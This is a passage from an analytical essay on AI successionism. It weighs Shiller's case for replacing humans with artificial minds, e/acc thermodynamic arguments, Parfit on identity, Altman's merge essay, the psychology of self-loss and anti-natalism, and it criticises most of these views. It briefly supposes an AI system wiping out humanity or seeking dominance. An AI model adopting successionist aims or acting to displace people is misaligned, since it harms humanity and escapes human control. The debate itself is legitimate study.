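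If the pollution is wrong all the same, Shiller reasons, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with much less well-being over one with much more, whoever lives in it. He finds it hard to accept this and yet deny that people should choose the better future when they have the chance. He therefore proposes what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. His argument then goes:

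1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so artificial lives could be much better than human lives and use fewer resources.
3. The Future Beneficence Principle is true, and humanity could die out in relative comfort.
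4. Resources are finite, so whatever sustains humans is not available to sustain better lives.
5. So humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller would not force replacement on living people, ask anyone to commit suicide, or bar anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

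The weakest point is the first premise, because nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious. Shiller is optimistic because artificial parts can increasingly do the work of neurons. If people built a creature from such parts and it behaved as humans do, he thinks they would feel considerable pressure to believe that it had experiences. But a system trained on millions of human descriptions of joy and grief might produce the right words without feeling anything. Alexander says that, with luck, any system clever enough to outcompete humans will be at least as conscious as they are. But he also says that consciousness may belong to only a few of the many useful ways of processing information, and that existing AI systems have nothing like the brain waves that accompany it in people. If the machines were not conscious, people would find out too late, if at all. The last human would die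 believing that happy successors were taking over, when in fact no one would remain whose life could go well.

Shiller calls this kind of doubt very reasonable, especially the doubt about whether anyone could ever know. He replies that it does not affect the moral question. A better understanding of minds might one day remove the doubt, and a critic with no other objection would then have to accept the conclusion. He is right, but until we have that understanding, his argument cannot justify anything that would be hard to undo.

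Sigal Samuel, the journalist who reported on the symposium, asks who would benefit from all this extra value, even if the machines were conscious. People who already exist would gain little from building them. The blissful machines would enjoy their lives, but if nobody built them, nobody would be missing out. Shiller's climate example is a strong reply because it seems to show that people can have reasons to choose a better future even when no particular person is better off for it. A critic who counts only benefits to those who will exist whatever we choose will struggle to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people not yet conceived.

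Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and to many people the end of their families and of everything humans have built would be an enormous loss. Shiller regards attachment to humanity as a bias akin to racial bias, which a fair-minded person would try to set aside, while Williams regards it as a loyalty that people are entitled to have. If Williams is right, this loss counts as part of the sacrifice, which may then be too large for Shiller's principle to apply.

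Shiller answers some other objections more easily. If struggle and imperfection make human lives worthwhile, he argues, designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of both, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the best amount. He concedes that medicine and genetics might improve humans instead, but expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. He also thinks artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that a small number of humans could remain for the sake of diversity.

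### The trouble with a single measure of value

Faggella wants the future to contain more of what he calls "potentia", Latin for power or capability. Rudolf Laine, who distinguished control succession from experiential succession, thinks words of this kind mislead people, and uses a story about a forest to explain why.

A man is enjoying a walk in the forest when a stranger offers him something better, plastic plants and drones that could supply more of whatever he likes about it, such as the greenness or the birds. The man says he prefers real plants. When pressed for reasons, he says they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The stranger promises plastic plants with more of all those properties and accuses him of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

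Laine thinks the problem is that nobody can list everything that makes a forest good. If engineers intensified the listed properties and neglected the rest, they might lose what mattered most. Love and happiness are harder to define than forests. Showing that people who tried the intensified version kept choosing it would not solve the problem, because someone who takes enough fentanyl may keep choosing fentanyl too.

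Laine then examines some quantities that people in the technology industry propose as the source of all value, and asks what the world would look like if each were maximized. A popular candidate is complexity. One standard measure of it is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A novel has more, but software can still compress it considerably because letters and phrases recur. Random data has the most because it contains no patterns that would make a shorter program possible.

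There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten digits shorter than that. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. Nearly all strings are therefore about as complex as their length allows, and nearly all are noise. By this measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, and the most complex possible universe would look like television static.

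Entropy does no better. It measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from outside. The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Gas squeezed into the corner of a room has fewer possible arrangements than gas spread throughout it, so it has lower entropy and tends to spread out. Leaving gravity aside, entropy is highest when everything is a thin, even gas at a single temperature and nothing further happens.

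Switching to negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, does not solve this problem, even though living bodies are highly ordered. Negentropy is greatest when entropy is zero, as in a perfect crystal at absolute zero, where the particles have only one possible arrangement. Living things fall somewhere between the crystal and the gas, so maximizing either entropy or negentropy would not produce them.

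Laine suspects that "intelligence" avoids this fate only because nobody has a formula for it, and he is equally suspicious of potentia. If potentia means capability, Alexander's unconscious paperclip machine would have plenty of it, which is already an obvious problem.

A successionist can reply that a good successor need not maximise a quantity such as complexity or entropy. Parents raise children without maximising a number, and people improve forests without a formula for their value. A forest with taller trees, more species and no mosquitoes would be better than most existing ones, while replacing its plants with plastic ones would be a poor way to improve it. Similarly, someone might know a particular AI system for thirty years, find it wiser and kinder than most people, and want it to inherit the world. Shiller's argument also appeals to well-being rather than to complexity or entropy,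 and he imagines creatures who fall in love and write novels.

That reply successfully defends the more thoughtful kinds of successionism. But people can tell that one forest is better than another because they can walk through both, and if the work goes badly they can replant. If machines completely replaced humans, no one would be left to make the comparison or reverse the decision.

### The direction of the universe

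The most ambitious argument comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The argument is based partly on dissipative adaptation, a theory the physicist Jeremy England developed to help explain how lifelike order could arise from lifeless matter.

The theory concerns particles that receive energy from an outside source, such as sunlight, which pushes them into new arrangements. If a change absorbs a lot of energy and releases it as heat, the particles are unlikely to go back the way they came, because the scattered heat would have to be concentrated again. These hard-to-reverse changes accumulate, and over time the particles may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy from that source.

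Statistical physics puts a number on the ratchet. If a change releases an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor of e raised to the power Q/kT. When Q is ten times kT, the factor is about 22,000. This exponential lies behind a statement by Verdon, which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy. He gives helping this process along as one of e/acc's goals. As an argument for succession, it amounts to this:

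1. The universe tends towards arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into more entropy.
2. Superhuman AI spreading through space would do this far better than humans can.
3. So people should build such AI as fast as possible, even if it replaces them.

The argument draws a conclusion about what people should do from premises that only describe what happens. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. The argument needs another premise, that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards, and this is very hard to believe. Human bodies tend to decay, but doctors don't conclude that they should help them decay. A wildfire turns a forest's stored energy into heat much faster than the living trees do, but that is no reason to start one. Following the advice to the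 end would produce the same thin gas that made entropy a poor measure of value.

The physics also supports less than e/acc claims. The factor of 22,000 compares the likelihood of one change with that of its reversal. It does not rank all possible futures or single out those with AI. Saying that the universe "favours" an outcome means only that the outcome is likely. Williams's objection to a cosmic point of view applies here too, because a probability is not a preference that anyone could respect or defy. And if the tendency were a law of nature, it would operate without anyone's help.

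Other defenders take the same step in different words. Truthdig quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as finding "beauty, grandeur, and greatness" in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. Page's phrase "natural and desirable" states both the fact and the judgement but doesn't connect them.

Verdon could give a better reply, because he doesn't always base his case on physics. When asked online whether preserving "the light of consciousness" required the consciousness to be human, he said it did not. He has also argued that humans are poorly adapted to life on other planets, so some other form of life will reach the stars instead. In this version of his argument, the good is consciousness itself, and he uses physics only to judge what is likely to spread it.

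That is coherent, but it repeats Faggella's argument about the flame and leaves the same uncertainty about which machines would be conscious. Thermodynamics cannot remove that uncertainty, because a swarm of machines collecting starlight would turn just as much energy into entropy if none of them felt anything. Not everyone in the movement accepts the conclusion, either. The investor Garry Tan has said that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots, and an issue of the movement's newsletter calls human flourishing a core value.

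### Sharing the future or giving it up

The arguments from offspring and from speciesism support sharing the world with machine minds. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, people should not treat them as mere property, and may owe them something like the freedom that parents allow grown children. None of that requires humans to disappear. The thermodynamic argument supports neither sharing nor replacement without a further reason to value what physics makes likely.

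Only the argument from greater value leads to replacement, and it depends on Shiller's fourth premise, that humans use up resources which could sustain better lives. But the value lost by keeping some humans may be small. Suppose that machine lives, if conscious, would produce ten times as much value as human lives from the same resources, and that there is a 50% chance they are conscious. Giving all resources to humans yields a value of 1, and giving them all to machines yields an expected value of 5. If humans keep 1% and machines receive the rest, the expected value is 4.96, less than 1% below the maximum, and there will still be people if the machines turn out to feel nothing. These numbers are invented, but if value rises in proportion to resources, keeping 1% for humans never lowers the expected value by more than 1%, however good the machine lives are.

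The research organisation Forethought made a similar proposal in 2026. Present-day values would govern the region of space around the Earth, while distant regions would go to whatever produces the most value. Shiller himself allows that a token number of humans could remain, because preserving a species does not take many members. A successionist who insists on complete replacement would have to explain why the machines need the last 1%.

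Successors also look more attractive if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and deserve protection from extinction, but think it might be useful to envisage a successor that could preserve and pass on that value if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity to the brink. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* agrees that it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if extinction were nearly inevitable. On this view, machines would inherit from humanity without anyone having to die to make room for them.

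## Why might losing one's identity seem acceptable or even attractive?

Derek Shiller and other defenders of replacement mostly treat the end of humanity as a loss worth accepting for something better. One could also argue that the loss is smaller than it looks. If people have no lasting self for death to destroy, they may lose less than they suppose by being absorbed into a machine mind or making way for one. The prospect may also appeal to some people without any argument, because people sometimes find it tiring to be themselves and enjoy forgetting who they are.

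### Parfit's teletransporter

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known modern argument that identity matters less than people think. Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by machine. When he presses a button, a scanner on Earth records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact copy of him out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and even has the cut Parfit got while shaving that morning.

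Some people regard teletransportation as a fast way to travel. Others think Parfit dies on Earth and someone exactly like him lives on Mars. Parfit then changes the story. A newer scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he walks out of the cubicle with a few days to live. He talks over a video link to his copy, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. These are clearly two people, since the copy feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. Most readers conclude that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit thinks the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

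Parfit reaches this view by asking what people have reason to care about when they care about their own future. His answer is a set of psychological ties that he calls Relation R. One part, connectedness, consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and a person can have more or fewer of them. The other part, continuity, consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. For memory, he counts connectedness as strong if each day has at least half as many direct links as in most actual lives. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being five, but she is continuous with that child because each day of her life was strongly connected to the day before.

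These ties usually depend on the survival of a particular brain, but Parfit argues that they would matter just as much if something else produced them. If artificial eyes gave blind people accurate and normal-seeming vision, it would be odd to reject them because they were not the usual cause of sight.

To show that Relation R can hold without identity, Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Both of the resulting people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But his relation to each of them contains everything that survival normally requires, so he thinks it would be absurd to treat having two such successors as equivalent to death.

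### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Another of Parfit's cases is closer to what people imagine when they talk about gradually turning into machines. All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him. In one version, a surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting a healthy replica of that part. In the other, the surgeon first removes all the old parts and then inserts all the replicas.

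Both patients end up with the same memories and the same new parts in the same arrangement. Yet it seems natural to say that the first brain survived, like a wooden ship whose crew replaces one plank at a time, and that the second did not. Parfit cannot believe that the order in which a surgeon removes and inserts parts could determine whether a patient lives or dies. He concludes that either a person is not the same thing as his brain, or being the same person is not what matters.

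Parfit also considers cases in which surgeons replace 1%, 10%, 60% or all of a person's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. Someone who thinks that people survive the small operations but not the large ones must believe in a critical percentage, beyond which replacing a few more cells would kill the patient. No experiment could find it, because every patient would wake up believing that he was the original. In the middle of the range, according to Parfit, "Am I about to die?" is an empty question, because the patient already knows everything that will happen, and "yes" and "no" are two ways of describing it.

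Parfit's replacement parts are living cells, but electronic parts would raise the same doubt about consciousness as Shiller's artificial creatures. If the electronic parts supported no experience, the patient's inner life might fade with each operation while his behaviour stayed the same, so observers might not notice. Once his inner life had gone, nobody would be left to have the memories and intentions that make up Relation R.

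### Why death seemed less bad

Parfit reports that he felt differently about his life and death once he stopped believing in a deep fact about who he was. Before, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he moved faster every year, with darkness at the end. Afterwards, the walls disappeared and other people seemed closer. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others, and he writes that "my death seems to me less bad".

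He got this effect partly by redescribing death. Instead of thinking "I shall be dead", he told himself that no future experiences would be tied to his present ones in certain ways. Death would break direct ties, such as memory, but looser ones would remain, because other people would remember him and some of their thoughts would show his influence.

Parfit presents this only as the arguments' effect on him, and allows that other people may react differently. He compares his remaining doubts to the fear he feels at a high window in a skyscraper, even though he knows he is safe. He expects that he would hesitate before pressing the green button, and doubts that any amount of argument would change that.

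### From survival to succession

Someone who shared Parfit's relief might extend his reasoning to machines:

1. What matters in survival is Relation R, not identity.
2. Relation R does not require a particular brain or body, so it could hold between a human being and a machine mind.
3. Future machine minds will carry on what human beings knew, valued and began.
4. So people need not lose anything that matters if machines absorb or succeed them.

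The first two steps are defensible, but the third replaces Relation R with something much weaker. An AI system that has learned from human writing inherits a great deal of knowledge, but not any particular person's memories or intentions. Its relation to the people of the past is roughly that of a reader to an author. Parfit includes this kind of influence among the looser ties that survive an ordinary death. A machine that merely comes after a person therefore offers that person no more than readers and students already do.

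Changing from human to machine in small steps, as a defender might propose, would not ensure that the person survives. Parfit illustrates this by imagining a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with dissimilar ones, so that the person who wakes up is less like him and more like the film star Greta Garbo. In the first few cases he acquires a taste for acting and a few of Garbo's apparent memories. In the last case the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. Neighbouring cases hardly differ, and Parfit thinks there is no sharp line between them, but he has no doubt that the person who wakes up in the last case is someone else.

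The cases in that range are separate operations, whereas a real merger might take centuries. Suppose that each year of upgrades preserved 99% of a person's remaining direct links to their original self. About 37% of the links would remain after 100 years, and about 5% after 300. Continuity would never break, because each day would closely resemble the day before, but connectedness would have almost vanished. Whether the original person should regard the final being as a survivor depends on whether continuity or connectedness matters more. An ordinary human life of 300 years would raise the same question. A machine that a company built separately has neither continuity nor connectedness with any person.

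Even where Parfit's argument succeeds, it concerns what people lose in their own deaths, and extinction would also end everything they care about in other people's lives. The argument comforted Parfit about his own death but gave him no reason to welcome human extinction. In the same book, he used his thought experiment about extinction to argue that the deaths of the last survivors would be a greater loss than all the deaths before them.

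### Merging with machines

Parfit's view lends most support to merging, since some kinds of merger would preserve Relation R. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicts that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he describes is that humans serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

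Altman's "merge" could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun, because phones and social media feeds influence what people do and feel. These kinds of merging differ greatly by Parfit's standard. Friendship with a chatbot changes a person as any friendship does, but it does not create Relation R between the two friends. An implant that helped with arithmetic would leave a person's memories and intentions almost untouched. Uploading might preserve them completely if the copy were accurate and conscious. The bootloader's successor would inherit nobody's memories.

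The essay argues for merging as a way to avoid conflict. Altman does not suggest that losing oneself would be pleasant, and he dislikes much of the merger he believes is under way. In a footnote he wistfully recalls having an attention span and says he is angry and unhappy more often than before. Merging might not prevent conflict if only some people did it, because the others would still face machines and enhanced humans more capable than themselves. Whether AI systems would try to dominate anyone depends partly on how people build them.

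Truthdig's hostile opinion piece *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that most people would refuse to become digital minds and that the owners of the technology would shut out the poor. It also calls merging a form of extinction, because uploaded people would no longer belong to the human species. That is true biologically, but if everyone uploaded willingly and the procedure worked, the species could disappear without anyone losing what Parfit thinks matters in survival. The objection about access is stronger, because a person left behind gains nothing from someone else's continuity.

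Altman's public remarks have varied in emphasis. Truthdig quotes a 2016 interview in which he called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a later blog post as saying that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) reports that he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, and contrasts this with the 2017 essay. The two statements are compatible if merging means using implants and assistants, but much harder to reconcile if it means leaving the human body behind.

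### The pleasure of losing oneself

Psychologists have studied the loss of self as both a feeling and an idea, including who fears it and who seeks it. In their main studies, they did not ask participants about being surpassed by AI. But the results can show that some of the proposed motives exist and how strong they are, which helps in judging whether those motives could plausibly lead people to welcome machine minds.

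In 1927 the French novelist Romain Rolland wrote to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, about a sensation of something limitless and unbounded. He called it "oceanic", which is now its usual name, and took it to be the source of religious feeling. At the start of *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud admitted that he could not find this feeling in himself, and suggested that it was left over from infancy, before a baby learns to tell itself apart from the world. He also noted that it brought Rolland no promise of personal immortality. Someone can evidently enjoy a sense of belonging to a greater whole without expecting to live on as an individual.

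The oceanic feeling, a sense of being one with the world, may help explain the attraction, because some people, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, describe the coming of machine minds as part of a vast cosmic process. But a person who has an oceanic feeling is still there to enjoy it, whereas someone whom machines had replaced would feel nothing. Freud's explanation from infancy is also speculative, since newborns can't tell us whether they distinguish themselves from their surroundings.

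In *Escaping the Self* (1991), the American social psychologist Roy Baumeister argues that maintaining a self is demanding for modern people, who must make choices, live up to standards and keep a good opinion of themselves. When they fall short, thinking about themselves becomes painful, and even success brings the strain of keeping it up. They find relief by narrowing their attention to the present moment and to simple sensations. Baumeister explains heavy drinking, masochism and some spiritual practices in this way. Leaving decisions to an authority may bring similar relief.

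An experiment Jay Hull and Richard Young published in 1983 supports part of this account. They told male social drinkers that they had done well or badly on an intelligence test, then invited them to a seemingly unrelated wine tasting. Among men who habitually thought about themselves a lot, those told they had done badly drank more than those told they had done well. Men who thought about themselves less did not show this pattern.

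However, the drinkers wanted a break from thinking about themselves and expected it to end by the next morning. Baumeister's theory could help to explain why people like to imagine being absorbed into something larger, especially after a humiliation or during a stressful period. Researchers could test whether people under greater pressure to live up to an image find this daydream more appealing, as the theory would predict. Wanting to forget oneself for an evening is far from wanting to vanish, and even further from wanting everyone else to vanish.

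### Ego dissolution and the fear of death

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", can weaken the sense of self within hours, an effect researchers call ego dissolution. Matthew Nour and colleagues (2016) developed an eight-item questionnaire to measure it and surveyed 691 people online. Respondents reported more ego dissolution on psychedelics than on alcohol or cocaine, and it tended to come with a feeling of unity with their surroundings.

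The best evidence that such experiences can ease the fear of death comes from cancer patients. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2016) studied 51 people with life-threatening cancer who were also depressed or anxious. Each patient took a high dose of psilocybin (22 or 30 mg per 70 kg of body weight) in one session and a very low dose (1 or 3 mg per 70 kg) in another, about five weeks apart and in random order. The high dose reduced depression, anxiety and fear of death. Six months later, about 80% of the patients still showed clinically significant improvement in depression and anxiety.

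Patients who had stronger mystical experiences during the session tended to improve more. But the researchers' measure of mystical experience covered joy, awe and a sense of the sacred as well as loss of self, so the trial cannot show whether patients feared death less because they had lived through the disappearance of the self and found it harmless. Many patients could probably tell which dose they had taken, and their expectations may also have helped them improve.

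A much larger survey provides weaker evidence. Mary Sweeney and colleagues (2022) questioned more than 3,000 people, most of whom had taken psychedelics, and about 90% said they had become less afraid of death. But the researchers had recruited people whose experiences had changed their beliefs about death, so the figure does not show how often psychedelics have this effect.

At most, this research makes it plausible that a powerful experience could lead someone to view the end of their own self calmly. A person can accept their own death and still care a great deal about who lives on. A dying woman who is at peace with her death, for example, may still want her grandchildren to inherit the world.

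### Monks who deny the self

Studying Tibetan Buddhist monastics can test whether *believing* there is no lasting self has the effect Parfit reported. Buddhist philosophers teach that people fear death because of the illusion of a self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues expected monastics, who study this doctrine intensively, to fear death less than other people and be more generous. They surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

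The monastics said they believed that there is no lasting self. When the researchers asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how similar they would be in five years to their present selves, every one of them answered 0. Almost all said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death. Yet they reported far more fear of the self's destruction than any other group did.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Cope with death by thinking there is no lasting self | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
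|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 45% | 3.0 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 75% | 3.6 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 57 | 67% | 3.3 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.1 | 26% |
| Non-religious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.3 | 31% |

*Similarity is the average of answers about one week, one year and five years ahead.*

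The last column comes from a test of generosity. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and that a single dose of medicine would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease, who might gain anything from a month or less to more than five years. Almost three-quarters of the monastics would keep the medicine no matter how much time the stranger would gain.

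When Nichols and colleagues added in other worries about death, such as its effect on family or punishment afterward, the monastics' total score was similar to that of most groups. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer. The scholars gave a score of 2.2 out of 7 for fear of self-annihilation, much lower than the monastics' own. The monastics knew the teaching but still feared self-annihilation.

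Buddhist philosophers offer an explanation that the researchers find plausible. They distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an inborn sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, and remembering their own past and imagining their own future may have sustained the inborn sense. Parfit similarly stayed nervous about the green button after accepting every argument for pressing it. Alternatively, monasteries may attract people already troubled by the thought of annihilation, and some monastics may have kept the medicine because they thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's.

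The survey suggests that a philosophical theory of the self is probably not enough to make most people feel that their own extinction is acceptable. An engineer who calmly says that identity is an illusion may be sincere and still be terrified when a machine is about to replace them. Parfit's report shows that such a theory can console someone, so it may be enough for a few people despite the result for the monastics.

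### Who approves of mind uploading

Research on uploading comes closest to the subject of machine minds. The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his collaborators have asked people to judge a story about a scientist who injects himself with microscopic robots. The robots replace his brain cells one at a time and copy their workings to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. The procedure is based on one that Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children*.

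*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 952 participants, of how people judge a scientist's decision to upload his mind. People who liked science fiction were more likely to approve of the decision, and people who valued moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn it. In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read that his mind had gone into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no detectable difference to their judgements, so they seem to have been reacting to the transfer itself rather than to machines in particular.

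In a larger study, *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,007 English speakers. People who approved of mind upload tended to score higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, and to be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers had also predicted a link with psychopathy but did not find one. The result is a poor reason to criticize people who hope to upload themselves. Laakasuo told PsyPost (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*) that the study was not about self-described transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. The scientist in the story also acts alone and without asking anyone, and manipulative people may have minded that less.

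In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) also compared the same 1,007 people's approval with their answers to questions about death and meaning. They had not planned these comparisons in advance. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.6 among people who believed nothing survives death, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the wider universe tended to approve less, but the correlation was weak (−0.19) and accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval. People who expect to leave a legacy may have less need of a digital afterlife, but the researchers say they cannot yet explain the pattern.

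In the 2018 research, people who were more anxious about death also tended to be more accepting of uploading. We would expect the opposite if uploading appealed mainly to people who wanted to be rid of themselves. In the story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, which encourages a hopeful reading and settles the question that troubled Parfit at the green button. Participants who approved were approving of an escape from death, and may have wanted very much to keep the self that a machine successor would leave behind.

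## Why would anyone want humanity to come to an end?

Most people who approve of mind uploading probably want somebody to go on living. But some people say they would be glad if humanity ended, and their reasons differ. Some want suffering to stop, while others want humans to answer for their cruelty, hope to clear away a society that has no place for them, or cannot stand waiting to find out what will happen. These wishes are a reason to welcome machine successors only if the machines would help fulfil them, and mostly the machines would not.

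Wanting humanity to end is also different from wanting to die. Suicidal feelings usually concern a person's own pain, and they often pass. When the psychologist Richard Seiden (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves, some of them decades earlier, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Someone who enjoys living can believe all their life that humanity should end, and that belief is not in itself a sign of illness. Anyone who has suicidal thoughts should talk to a doctor or call a crisis line, whatever they think about humanity's future.

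### An end to suffering

Philosophical pessimists believe that life contains more bad than good and that it would be better if no life existed. The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann turned this belief into a plan for ending the universe. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), he argued that people pass through three illusions: that they can be happy in this life, that they will be happy after death, and that progress will make later generations happy. Once they have seen through all three, they will want only an end to pain.

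Hartmann hoped that civilisation would advance until people could decide together to stop willing, which would end everything at once. He did not recommend suicide, which removes one sufferer and leaves the rest. He thought that having no more children would also fail, because he believed that a blind, unconscious will lay behind nature and would sooner or later produce humans again, or something like them, and the misery would start again.

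Few philosophers now accept Hartmann's picture of the universe, but his doubt about extinction doesn't depend on it. Animals suffered long before there were humans and would go on suffering after them, and evolution might produce another intelligent species.

The best-known living pessimist, the South African philosopher David Benatar, defends anti-natalism. Metz, in *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been*, defines the position as the view that having children is always wrong to some degree, and often wrong all things considered. Benatar's main argument, from his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), compares a person's existence with the same person never existing.

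| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain, while the pleasures of existing are no real advantage, because missing them is not bad for someone who never exists. It follows that any life containing some pain, even a blissful one with a single pinprick, is worse than never existing. Benatar accepts this, and he also argues that actual lives are much worse than most people believe.

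Benatar defends treating pain and pleasure differently by pointing out that it explains some common judgements. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in agony, but they don't think couples have a duty to create happy children. They also don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Critics reply that Benatar applies different standards to pain and pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure can be bad when nobody exists to miss it. If only effects on actual people count, neither absence is good or bad. They can also explain the judgement about children by pointing out that people generally have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits. This explanation seems better because it does not imply that a pinprick could outweigh a lifetime of happiness.

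Benatar's conclusion applies to all sentient life (life that can feel), not just humans. *Can human extinction be morally desirable?* (Van Niekerk, 2022) disputes the claim that the extinction of all such life would be morally desirable. Benatar, quoted in The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism*, suggests that people resist the idea partly because they cannot correctly imagine a world without sentient life.

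Benatar does not want anyone to bring about human extinction by force. Farsight's *The case for anti-natalism* describes the consequence of Benatar's argument as the voluntary extinction of the human race. In his book, Benatar distinguishes between a species dying out and being killed off, and between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. People who already exist usually have an interest in staying alive, so he can consistently regret that they were born and oppose killing them. An AI system that wiped out humanity would therefore be doing something he condemns.

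### Misanthropy

Benatar also argues from the harm humans do to others. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015), he claims that people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm. The duty is presumptive because it can be outweighed, though he thinks it very rarely is. His evidence of this harm is the pain and death that humans inflict on each other and on animals, partly by damaging the environment.

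The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "misanthropic" for arguments about the harm that humans cause, and "philanthropic" for arguments about the harm that new people would suffer. Someone could think that most human lives are delightful and still accept the misanthropic argument because animals suffer in factory farms.

This argument is about preventing future harm. A person can also want humanity to be punished for past harm, and the two wishes are easy to confuse. When colleagues told Andrew Critch that humanity probably did not deserve to survive, they may have meant either. But extinction would be a very poor punishment. History's worst offenders are already dead, a sudden extinction would kill infants along with torturers, and a gentle one, in which people stopped having children, would hardly punish anyone.

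Preventing harm is a more reasonable aim, but people can pursue it without disappearing. Ending factory farming, for example, would remove much of the suffering that Benatar describes. He could answer that humans have had thousands of years to improve and are still cruel, but their record doesn't show how their successors would behave. An AI system trained on human writing might learn cruelty from it, or treat animals as carelessly as people do.

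### The need for chaos

A few people seem to enjoy the thought of everything falling apart. The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux set out to measure this attitude in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023). They define the need for chaos as a wish to destroy the existing order so that something new can begin. Their questionnaire asks people how far they agree with seven statements, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things".

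In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. One statement in it, which comes close to a wish for human extinction, describes fantasising about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their answers. Between 60% and 70% of people in each country rejected nearly all the statements. Another 8% to 13% were classed as "rebuilders", because they wanted to tear down institutions but took little pleasure in destruction. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rebuilders gave the disaster fantasy an average of 3.5, slightly below the midpoint.

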